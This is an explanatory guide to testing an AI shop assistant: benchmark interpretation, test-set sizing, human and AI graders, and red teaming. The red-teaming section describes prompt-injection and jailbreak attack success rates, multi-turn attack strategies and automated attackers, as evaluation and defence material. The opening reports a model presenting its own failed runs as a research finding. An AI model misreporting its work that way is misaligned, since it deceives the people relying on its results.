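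An earlier round helps explain what such scores mean. It had 11 tasks in five areas, and each model got roughly the briefing a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt per task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models each met 65% of the grading criteria, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if a person had submitted it. The criteria a model meets may also be the easy ones. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

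With so few tasks, luck could account for much of a 17-point gap. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure). The 95% margin of error would be $2.23\times 25/\sqrt{11}$, or about 17 points, as large as the gap. The order reversed in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, where Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 work tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Epoch's result is therefore a poor reason for the shop to choose Fable, though it does give the shop a good reason not to choose between the two models by their index scores.

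A single score also averages over differences that matter to a particular buyer. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. The software around the model also affects results. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two commercial coding agents, and it scored 64 out of 100 in one and 53 in the other, a difference that no benchmark of the model alone could have predicted.

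### Leakage and saturation

Leakage, also called contamination, means that a model has already seen the test questions or answers, usually in its training data, and so scores higher than it would on new questions. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts models and datasets, cites analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions were retrievable from public sources and performance fell by 15% without the leak. Losing 3% of the questions can't lower a total score by 15% unless the score was very low to begin with, so the drop presumably applies only to the leaked questions. In that case, this kind of leak changes the total score by about half a percentage point. The figures are second-hand and don't cover leaks through training data, which are harder to detect.

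Testers can check whether a model is relying on what it has read about a test by trying it on new material of the same kind. Epoch AI has models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly a decade old and widely discussed online. Mantell and Stewart describe how researchers repeated the test on this year's sequel, which models know less about. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, against 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Astra clearly wasn't relying only on what it had read about the old game. Testers can also keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

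A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. At the original game's basic difficulty, this took six months, as the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs. At the hardest difficulty, the top two still won only 20% and 17% of runs, so a harder version of the same test can restore its usefulness.

Language models make it easy to add more, and more varied, test cases. The shop can give a model its policies and ask for 200 questions that combine different products, delivery dates and kinds of customer. But the model may write unnaturally tidy questions, repeat itself or supply wrong expected answers, so an expert still has to check its work. Models can also distort cases that people wrote. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes APEX-Agents, a benchmark whose tasks came from bankers, consultants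 and lawyers. Its makers used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how closely the results still resemble ordinary work. Machine-written cases are most useful for filling gaps between real ones and least useful for estimating how often customers will meet a failure.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant passes 92 of the 100 hidden cases. The simple margin of error used for the surveys above works badly near 0% and 100% (for 100 passes out of 100 it gives a margin of zero). Wilson's formula behaves better. For an observed pass rate $p$ in $n$ cases, with $z=1.96$, the 95% interval is

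$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

which for 92 out of 100 runs from about 85% to 96%. The true failure rate could be 4% or 15%, and the shop would plan very differently for each. With 400 cases and the same pass rate, the interval narrows to between 89% and 94%. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

For rare, serious errors the shop hopes to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

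$$(1-f)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 cases, the true rate may still be about 1%. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, that would be 100 failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent draws from what customers ask, and they often aren't. Suppose the 300 cases are ten rewordings each of 30 conversations. If the assistant handles one conversation correctly, it will probably pass most of the ten cases built from it, so the tenth adds little information. A standard correction divides the number of cases by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 300 cases count as about 55 independent cases, and a test with no failures is consistent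 with a failure rate of roughly 5%. The same applies to cases that share a policy document or template.

Running each case several times distinguishes consistent failures from occasional ones, though it doesn't create new cases either. An assistant that always fails the same 10 cases in 100 and one that fails every case a tenth of the time both average 90%, but the first passes 90 cases in all five of five runs, while the second does so for only about 59. Princeton University researchers point out that the first pattern allows a targeted fix (the shop could send those questions to staff), while the second does not. In its report AI 800-3, NIST uses a regression model to separate such sources of variation in results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

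### What current guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a voluntary guide that NIST released as a draft in January 2026 for deployers, developers and outside evaluators. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The July 2026 document builds on it. In it, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to:

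- write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure
- read the test items where they can, and check that they match the intended use
- choose a suitable level of difficulty, with varied items and a low risk of leakage
- work out beforehand how many items they need
- start with small runs, keep full logs and report the uncertainty
- read transcripts, above all of failures and odd results, and sort the failures into types

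Calculating beforehand how many cases a test needs is called power analysis. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 90% to 95%, for example, the shop would need about 435 cases per version, or usually fewer if both versions answer the same cases. Most small deployers will have fewer cases than that, so they can expect to detect only large changes.

The Princeton University researchers support the draft's structure but object that benchmark tests measure almost nothing but accuracy. In over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They want evaluators to run each task several times, reword it, and report the worst outcomes along with the average. This seems right for a shop whose assistant can issue refunds, since an average doesn't distinguish a badly formatted reply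 from a payment to the wrong person.

Both documents are mainly about existing benchmarks, and the network explicitly leaves out how to build new tests. NIST's draft AI 200-2, which appeared only in August 2026, is closer to what the shop needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to develop their own assessments.

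### Signs of a poor test set

A score near 100% may mean the assistant is good, or that the cases are too easy or have leaked. The shop can find out by writing 30 new cases from last week's conversations. If the score on those is much lower, the old set is no longer informative. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from their test once a model could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The shop would keep such a case to check that later versions still pass it, but leave it out when comparing models.

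Scores unrelated to complaints are a more serious sign. Staff can sort a month's complaints into the same types as the test cases. If a third of complaints concern delivery dates and no test case does, the set omits a common problem. If the score rises over several versions while complaints per conversation stay the same, the cases probably test the wrong things. The measure can also be too narrow. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its initial level. A shop that scored only accuracy would not notice its assistant giving every customer the same reply.

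Results that change with wording can point to a fault in the test set or in the assistant. To check, staff can write 20 of the questions in five ways each without changing their meaning. If many verdicts change, they should first read the replies, because the grading rule may be rejecting good answers that use unexpected words. If the replies really are worse, the assistant has a weakness that Princeton University researchers found in many agents, which often handle a failed connection but have trouble with a rephrased request. A test set with only one phrasing per question would miss this weakness, so the shop should keep the rewordings and count each group of five as little more than one case.

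## Grading the outputs: rules, people and AI judges

The shop now has 400 test cases and needs a way to decide which of the assistant's replies are acceptable, for every new version of the assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to choose the fastest, most reliable and most scalable grading method, and ranks grading by code first.

### Rules

A rule is a few lines of code that return pass or fail. Exact match suits questions with one short answer, such as whether an order qualifies for a refund. Format checks confirm that a refund request contains the fields the payment software requires. Testers grade a program by running it. Three of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents make changes only in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), where rules check the changes before they reach the live system.

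Rules are often more useful for checking results than for checking wording. When the assistant reports a refund, code can search the payment records for that order number and amount, which catches a false report without judging the wording. The check gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing, so the shop can run it on every live reply.

Rules work badly when a correct answer can be worded in many ways, as when the assistant explains a return deadline. Some older metrics give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measure similarity of wording rather than medical correctness. RAND, a research organisation, also reports that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks. Staff can check whether a rule is too strict or too loose by reading 20 replies it rejected and 20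 it accepted.

### People

Experts can tell whether an answer is right, but they are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a price of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. Paid raters can apply a simple criterion to many replies. Users can say whether a reply helped, but they judge only what they can see, so a customer may be happy with a promise that company policy doesn't allow.

Raters need written criteria, since "Is this a good reply?" leaves too much to taste. The conditions that the shop wrote for its test cases can serve. Two people should then grade the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they grade 100:

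| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 80 | 5 |
| First rater rejects | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90%, but two people who accept most replies will often agree by luck. Each accepts 85%, so chance alone would produce agreement on $0.85^2+0.15^2$, or 74.5%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieve:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.61$$

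where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Now suppose that failures are rarer and the four cells hold 89, 5, 5 and 1. The raters still agree on 90%, but kappa drops to 0.11. Of the 11 replies that at least one of them rejected, they both rejected only one, so they have hardly any shared idea of what a failure is.

Agreement between real experts can be little better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own specialties. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74–77% of the time. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, usefulness, sources and completeness, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues call the higher values moderate to high, but on a common scale anything from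 0.21 to 0.40 is only "fair".

When experts disagree, they should first read the disputed replies together. If one of them made a mistake, they correct the verdict. If the criterion was ambiguous, they rewrite it and independently grade a new batch, because agreement on replies they have already discussed proves little. Sometimes one rater disagrees with all the others. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gave each of six medical experts 15 control items among 200 and dropped one expert whose verdicts on the controls were unlike the others'. Dropping an outlier is reasonable if the rater was careless, but it risks removing the expert who knows the subject best.

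Expert graders can genuinely disagree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians graded how AI systems handled 50 cases that lacked information. One accepted 52% of the responses and the other accepted 70%. A third expert can settle such disagreements under a rule fixed in advance, but the tester should still report both figures, because a buyer who saw only one couldn't tell how much the result depends on the grader.

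### Setting up an AI judge

An AI judge receives the question, the reply, the grading criterion and usually the relevant policy, and returns a verdict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites scale and consistency as the advantages of automated grading.

Testers can calculate a failure rate when a judge scores outputs one at a time. Having the judge compare two outputs helps them choose between versions, though the preferred reply may still be wrong. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which comparisons were more accurate than fixed scoring criteria in expert fields. A panel combines the verdicts of several models by voting or averaging.

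Setting up a judge for the shop would go like this:

1. Write one narrow criterion, such as whether the reply states the correct return deadline. Tone and accuracy need separate checks, because a judge can be good at one and bad at the other. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched human ratings on only some of 11 criteria.
2. Have people label a sample of replies by hand. The sample needs enough failures to measure sensitivity, and they can't all come from replies the judge has flagged, or its sensitivity will look perfect.
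3. Run the judge on the sample and calculate its sensitivity and specificity.
4. Read its mistakes, revise the instructions, and test them on labelled replies that played no part in the revision.
5. Repeat the measurement after any change to the judge's model or instructions. LangChain and Microsoft both recommend this, according to Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If the assistant's own model changes, staff should also label some of its new replies, since the judge may make different mistakes on them.

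Retesting a judge after revising it matters because sensible changes can make it worse. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving a small open model five examples scored by physicians lowered its agreement with physicians on one task from 76% to 67%. An automatic tool for improving instructions lowered agreement on another task from 72% to 63%. Further training on 2 to 46 cases per task raised agreement by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks, but few organizations could do this themselves.

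AI judges are most reliable on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list, with at least 95% precision and at least 96% recall when a clinician checked its work. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement with people of 0.82–0.93 for structured tasks such as documentation, but 0.47–0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another about as poorly on the harder tasks, so a better judge could not have raised agreement on them much.

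### Errors of order and length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI judge's verdict depends on which text comes first. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared every pair of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and on up to 53% for the least consistent. The summary next to the article in the judge's instructions usually had the advantage. If the verdict changes with the order, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the test doesn't need people to label which summary is better.

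The summaries were very similar and about equally long, so the judges often had little basis for choosing between them. Comparing a good reply with a bad one would probably produce fewer reversals. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it reason through each criterion first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. The shop can also run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins twice.

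The size of the position bias depends on the model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, choosing the second text in both orders for 794 of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142. Scoring one reply at a time doesn't remove order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores shift with the order in which the instructions list the possible scores, and with the order of the criteria.

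Length also affects verdicts. Before Zarei and colleagues limited the length of the summaries, the longer one won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. With the limit, the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can include more. The physicians in Feng's study also tended to rate longer answers higher for accuracy and completeness. Testers can hand-grade some of the long and short replies that the judge passed, to see whether it missed more errors in the long ones.

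### Preference for the judge's own output

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. To separate the two, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question with the names hidden. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names slightly reduced the effect, so the cause is more likely a shared style or way of reasoning than a preference for answers that carry the model's own name. The physicians' review was unfinished, so the study doesn't show whether a model's rankings of its own answers were more or less accurate than those of the other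 seven.

Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on four medical tasks, which may be because their judges scored answers against detailed criteria instead of ranking them against each other. In Ansari's study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded against criteria, including among outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

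*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family or models that behave like them. If the shop's assistant runs on a Claude model, a judge from another company is safer, though the shop still has to measure that judge's errors.

### Weak performance in expert fields

Buckley and colleagues compared three AI judges, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with physicians who had scored answers to clinical cases. The models used the same published criteria as the physicians.

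| Task | Best AI judge's agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | 91% (Claude) | 88% |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |
| NEJM case conferences | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Management cases | 84% (Claude) | 95% |

The table shows only the best of three judges on each task, so it overstates how well the judges did overall. On the Landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% and 30% of the time. Without scores from its own physicians, a hospital could not have known to use Gemini instead.

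Feng and colleagues had three models judge the same comparisons as the physicians in their study. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which of four AI systems was best, but not about how the other three ranked. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.20. OpenEvidence, whose tool the physicians preferred, supplied the questions and sent out the survey, which is a reason for some caution about its win. Its involvement casts less doubt on the gap between models and physicians, though the physicians' weak agreement with one another accounts for some of that gap.

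Judging too leniently is a more dangerous error than getting a ranking wrong. In the 50 cases with missing information, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 responses that the clinicians had rejected by consensus, and rejected only one that they had accepted. The other three judges also erred mostly on the lenient side. A hospital relying on these judges would have thought its system safer than the clinicians did.

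Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all miss the same errors, the vote is no better than one judge. In Feng's study, a panel's ranking scored −0.07, below two of its three members. On Buckley's Landmark cases, a panel reached 44%, while Gemini alone reached 68%. *AI Consilium* reports only limited gains from panels.

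### Correcting the judge's count

Even a fairly good judge gives the wrong failure rate if the shop simply counts its flags. Suppose it flags 12% of replies, and on hand-labelled cases its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the flags consist of real failures that the judge catches and good replies that it flags by mistake:

$$0.12=0.80\,\theta+0.05\,(1-\theta)$$

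Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{0.12+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.07}{0.75}\approx 9.3\%$$

Of 1,000 replies, about 93 are failures. The judge flags about 75 of them, along with 45 good replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

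The 9.3% is less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating a 95% interval that includes this uncertainty. With 1,000 judged replies and a labelled set of 100 failures and 100 good replies, the interval runs from about 2% to 15%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because good replies are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. Under the paper's rule for dividing up the labels, the shop would label nearly four good replies for every failure. With 160 good replies and 40 failures, still 200 labels in total, the interval narrows to about 4% to 14%.

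But if staff graded 200 random replies by hand and found the same failure rate, Wilson's interval would be narrower, at about 6% to 14%. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. None of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels for direct grading, though a judge did on an easier benchmark. Anthropic advises developers to prefer many questions with automated grading to fewer that people grade well, but this can be bad advice for estimating one overall failure rate. The judge's advantage is that it grades every reply, so it can find individual failures, and it can grade the model's next version without waiting for staff.

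The correction fails when the judge is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the judge must at least be more likely to flag a failure than a good output. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.05, the formula divides by 0.05, which multiplies any error in the flag rate by 20. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example flagged 4% of replies, the estimated failure rate would be −1.3%, probably because the judge's specificity was higher than the labelled sample suggested.

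It also fails when the judge's error rates change. A change in how often the assistant fails does no harm by itself. But if a new version writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 92%, the same 12% flag rate means a true failure rate of 5.6%, and the shop will still report 9.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this problem when it used a judge to find similar points in reviews of scientific papers. It measured the judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs, including some where both reviewers were human, a kind the labelled set did not contain. The study acknowledges that its assumption that the error rates carry over is plausible but untested.

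Fiedler shows that such an assumption can produce badly wrong results. Two small models answered biology questions with known answers, and one was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. In the judge's uncorrected verdicts, the better model was 12.7 points behind. After both models' scores were corrected with one shared set of error rates, it was 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The shared rates could not fit both models because the judge was much worse at grading the better model's answers. Using separate error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Another method, which starts from the hand-labelled result and gives a weak judge little weight, correctly placed the better model ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and weakening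 the claim when they are poor.

### Sending doubtful cases to experts

To avoid relying on the judge alone, the shop can send experts the replies with uncertain verdicts, plus a random share of the rest, as two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did. The shop can have the judge rate its confidence in each verdict, or treat a verdict as uncertain if it changes when the judge runs twice or differs between two models.

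Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 replies in a week and the judge is unsure about 150. Experts read all 150 and find 40 failures. They also read 85 of the 850 replies that the judge confidently passed, chosen at random, and find 2 failures. Each of those 85 represents ten replies, so an estimated 20 of the 850 are missed failures. Adding the 40 gives an estimated 60 failures for the week, or 6% of replies. Because the estimate of missed failures is based on only two cases, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 6 to 70. The shop would need to pool several weeks of results before drawing conclusions about a trend.

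A busy team will be most tempted to drop the random sample, because nearly everything in it is fine. Without it, the shop would never learn about errors that the judge makes with confidence, such as the lenient verdicts on missing information. Feng and colleagues also found their AI judges overconfident, with wider margins between systems than the physicians gave. If the random checks start finding more failures, the shop can send more replies to experts while it looks for the cause.

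Experts should grade replies before they see the judge's verdict, because seeing it may sway them. Staff then add the experts' verdicts to the labelled set, but they must record which replies came from the random sample. The doubtful replies are harder to grade than usual, so a sensitivity or specificity calculated from them alone would be wrong for ordinary traffic.

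## Red teaming: deliberate attempts to make a system fail

Most of the shop's 400 test cases come from customers who wanted an honest answer. But someone who wants money the shop doesn't owe them will try a different approach each time the assistant refuses. In red teaming, testers play that person. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the term comes from American war games in which a red team played the enemy, and cybersecurity teams used it before AI developers did.

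People still use the term "red teaming" loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that offering red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and industry acknowledged that no best practices existed. CSET later reviewed 23 tools for red teaming and related tests and still found few established standards. A firm's statement that it red-teamed a product therefore means little unless the firm also says who tested it, for what and how.

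### The threat model

A threat model describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the situations in which they might matter, including the people involved. According to CSET, this choice shapes all the others because it determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as harmful. CSET compares this to a bank hiring people to break in. Testers posing as burglars need lockpicks, while those posing as con artists need staff files and would be exposed by carrying lockpicks.

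With CSET's headings, two threat models for the shop might look like this:

| | Dishonest customer | Careless customer |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Look up orders, issue refunds | Look up orders, issue refunds |
| Person | Wants money the shop doesn't owe, and has all evening | Has two open orders and doesn't say which one is faulty |
| Weakness | Accepts a false claim | Guesses the order |
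| Harm | The shop loses money | The customer gets the wrong refund |
| Possible defence | Payment software checks every claim | Assistant asks for the order number |

Microsoft's red team plays both attackers and ordinary users. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe what the team learned from more than 80 exercises. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it out. The team starts from a possible harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it, and it skips attacks that a small model wouldn't understand. It also tests whole products. In one video application, it found an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have given an attacker access to internal resources, a weakness that testing the model alone would have missed.

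The organisers also decide how much of the system testers may see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between access to a model's parameters, to its output probabilities and to its text alone. As is usual in security research, the paper assumes that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. The shop's testers will mostly work through the chat window, but they should also get the assistant's written instructions, because a determined customer may discover them.

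The instructions that testers receive can change the results too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words of rules and strategies. They then had a program attack five models a total of 22,500 times, using the same method but 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. But all 45 versions came from five originals, so other differences between the originals may explain both gaps.

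The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of model (1.31). Some of that effect must be because models are better protected against some harms than others. A red-teaming exercise that finds no failures is evidence only about the harms its instructions covered.

### From a first success to a fix

Suppose a tester gets the assistant to promise a refund 45 days after delivery. The tester saves the whole conversation, the tool calls, and the versions of the model and the shop's instructions. The tester should also save failed attempts, because they are needed to calculate the success rate. The record should show whether the refund tool paid the refund or the assistant only promised one.

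The tester then repeats the conversation in new chats to see how often the failure recurs. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. If the shop's assistant repeats its promise in 3 chats out of 50, the tester can use Wilson's formula to estimate that the true rate is between about 2% and 16%.

At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. The shop could add a sentence about late refunds to the assistant's instructions, but a limit in the payment software is safer because it applies no matter what the assistant writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text can produce any output.

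The retest starts with the original conversation and rewordings of it. Testers who know what changed should then try to get around the fix. They also need to test honest requests, since an assistant that refuses every refund would pass all the other tests. Anthropic tests its coding agent with 61 malicious requests that it should refuse and 61 legitimate ones, some of them sensitive, that it should help with. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds, partly because a repair can create a new weakness.

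### People and programs

| | Generalists | Domain experts | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Many different ideas, few attempts at each | Deep in one field | Thousands of variations on a few ideas |
| Cost | Moderate | High | Low per attempt, plus set-up and checking |
| Tend to find | Offensive replies, uses nobody planned for | Plausible but wrong advice, realistic fraud | Rare failures, inputs no person would type |
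| Tend to miss | Errors that only a specialist would notice | Problems outside their field | Strategies that nobody gave them |

The columns for people are based more on experience than on measurement, because direct comparisons of generalists and experts on the same system are hard to find. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends using members of the public alongside experts, since they widen the range of risks tested. Microsoft's team brings in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons, where neither its own staff nor an AI judge can tell how harmful an answer is. A generalist might get a medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose without noticing. Many red teams may lack such specialists, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that none of the 22 practitioners interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. The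 shop's expert could be whoever investigates refund fraud.

There is better evidence on how automated attempts compare with manual ones. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. In each puzzle, players try to make a language model do something forbidden, such as reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

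Much of that gap may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. One program succeeded on attempt 614, long after most people would have given up. People who can write such a program are probably also more skilled than the average player, and 41% of players never solved a puzzle. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the manual times include more of the easy puzzles. The authors work for Dreadnode, which runs the puzzle platform.

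Nasr and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that skilled people routinely outperform existing automated attacks. More than 500 people took part in their online competition, and together they broke every scenario. Both findings can be right, because Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, whereas Mulla and colleagues measured how often a typical player did.

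People and programs also find different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural inputs that programs find, while automated tools don't on their own produce some strategies that people invented, such as building up to a request over several messages. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that the cost of paying people limits the number and variety of test cases. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people find a promising approach and programs try its variations. Microsoft's team works in much this way, using its own free tool, PyRIT. This approach seems right for the shop too, if it can afford only a few days of an expert's time.

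### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. It means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each independent attempt has a success probability of $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of 392 attempts, which gives 98%. The number comes from a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the older one was scored on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests with no disguise, 50 times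 each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study had scored 88%.

Real tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, show how far the two kinds of rate can differ. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic.

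| Test | Success per attempt | At least one success | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, known attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% | 15 |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% | 100 |
| Fable 5.1, attacks by a trained program | 9.3% | 78% (31 of 40 scenarios) | 200 |
| Fable 5.1, the same program after more training | 56.9% | 95% (38 of 40 scenarios) | 200 |

The formula would predict a 99% success rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but attacks succeed easily on some targets and almost never on others. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate after several attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for a single attempt.

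The figure that matters to the shop depends on the attacker. A fraudster who can keep opening new chats gets many attempts, unless the shop blocks accounts after repeated refusals. Anthropic considers its 200-attempt tests harsher than real life, because the attacking program trained on the same scenarios used in the test and real attackers risk detection with each attempt.

The rate also depends on what the testers attacked. In the test with the less trained program, Anthropic's safety filters sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 9.3% rate is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself, though it fairly describes the product that customers use.

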